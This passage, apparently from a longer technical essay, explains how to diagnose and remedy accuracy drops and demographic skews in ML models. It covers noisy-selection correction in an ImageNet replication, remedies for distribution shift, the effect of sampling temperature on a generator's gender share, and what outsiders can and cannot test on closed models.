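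Suppose that 90% of people accept a clear picture and 60% accept an unclear one, and that clear pictures make up 80% of the original set but 20% of the new pool. We match pictures that 8 of 10 workers accepted. By Bayes' rule, about 86% of the matched pictures from the original set are clear, but only 29% of those from the pool are. Their true acceptance rates therefore average 86% and 69%, even though all of them scored 80%.

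Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per picture. The original pictures now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, reversing the earlier order. They then estimated how accurate the classifiers would be if the true frequencies matched:

| Estimate | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Matching on the new measurements | 5.7 points |
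| Also correcting for noise with the jackknife, which leaves out one worker at a time | 4.6 points |
| Modelling the noise directly | 3.6 points |

On the last estimate, noisy selection explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The remaining 3.6 points have a margin of error of 1.5, and Engstrom and colleagues can't say how much of that remainder comes from changed pictures, changed standards among the workers or excessive tuning to the old test set. Their correction also weakens one argument against excessive tuning as a cause. Before it, each point gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, but afterward the figure was indistinguishable from 1.

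When someone matches captions to prompts by similarity score, some captions will score well by accident, because the score is only a rough measure of whether two texts call for the same pictures. Any gap that remains after matching may therefore come from poor matches and not from the model. This is a reason for caution about methods that assign a cause to the remaining gap. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), for example, tests whether changes in the mix of borrowers explain a credit model's decline and attributes everything left over to the model.

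### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Finding | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| The mix of inputs changed, but training covered all of them | Reweight the training data |
| Some inputs in use never appeared in training | Collect examples of them |
| Only the shares of the labels changed | Correct the probabilities for the new shares |
| The relation between inputs and labels changed | Add a missing variable, or collect new labels |
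| Captions and prompts differ | Rewrite one to resemble the other |
| Probabilities differ from the matched training share | Improve the training or the model |
| Outputs differ from the probabilities | Change the decision rule, or ask for percentages |
| The labels measure the wrong thing | Choose another target |

Two experiments by Cai and colleagues illustrate the first two rows. When they trained the employment model only on people aged 25 or under, it had 66% accuracy on the general population, and training on more people of all ages raised this to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented in the data, reweighting alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. However, their decomposition didn't separate the two cases cleanly. In both, the largest term was for inputs that are rare in training, which by itself would have suggested collecting more data.

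A remedy can also reduce one source of error while increasing another. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains a satellite-image classifier to use features that look alike in old and new pictures. Compared with ordinary training, the method cut the accuracy lost to changed features from 7.4 points to 1.7. But it raised the accuracy lost to a changed relation between features and labels from about zero to 5.3 points, and the classifier did no better on the new pictures.

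The developer of the invented generator might try to repair it with data alone. Rewritten captions and better training raise the model's probability of a woman from 18% to the full 30%, but at a temperature of 0.5 the outputs still show only 15.5% women because the framing skew remains. The developer could add pictures of women until they made up 39.6% of the training data, which would bring the outputs to 30%. But the generator would then have two skews that cancel only at that temperature. At a temperature of 1 it would show 40% women, and at 0.22 only 13%. Leaving the data at 30% and drawing at random would give the right share without needing a second skew to offset the first.

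### When the developer withholds data or probabilities

Outsiders can't run all six checks on a closed model. Without the training data, they can compare its outputs with a population or with parity, but they can't tell how much of a skew came from that data. They also can't match captions to prompts, or be sure that a supposedly held-out test question wasn't in the training data.

If the probabilities are hidden too, you can't tell from the outputs alone how much of the skew comes from what the model learned and how much from how it answers. A generator whose pictures show 4.6% women may have learned a share of 4.6% and be sampling at a temperature of 1, have learned 18% and be sampling at 0.5, or have learned 30% and be sampling at 0.28.

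Varying the temperature setting shows that the decision rule affects the skew, but it can't reveal the share the model learned unless the user knows what the setting does. Suppose the share of women is 18% at a setting of 1 and 4.6% at 0.5. These results fit a model that learned 18%. They fit a model that learned 32% equally well if the company's software secretly halves whatever temperature the user chooses. A service that reports probabilities for only the few most likely tokens creates a similar problem, because the list omits the rare answers.

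Outsiders can still vary their prompts, compare sampled outputs with stated percentages and test calibration on their own labelled cases. Their conclusions apply only to the product they tested. Tigre and Souto limit their diagnoses to a particular type of question, model version, prompt, population and time, so an update may require new tests.

Human data also leave some assumptions untestable. Tigre and Souto simulated surveys in which people's willingness to reply depended on the answer they would have given. Their correction was off by about 0.23, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time. Researchers can't detect this problem from the replies they receive, because they would also need the answers of the people who didn't reply.

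A developer could publish two figures for a given prompt without releasing its data or its model. The first is the share of women in training pictures with similar captions, and the second is their share in pictures the model generates by random sampling without guidance. An outsider could then tell whether most of the skew arose before, during or after training.
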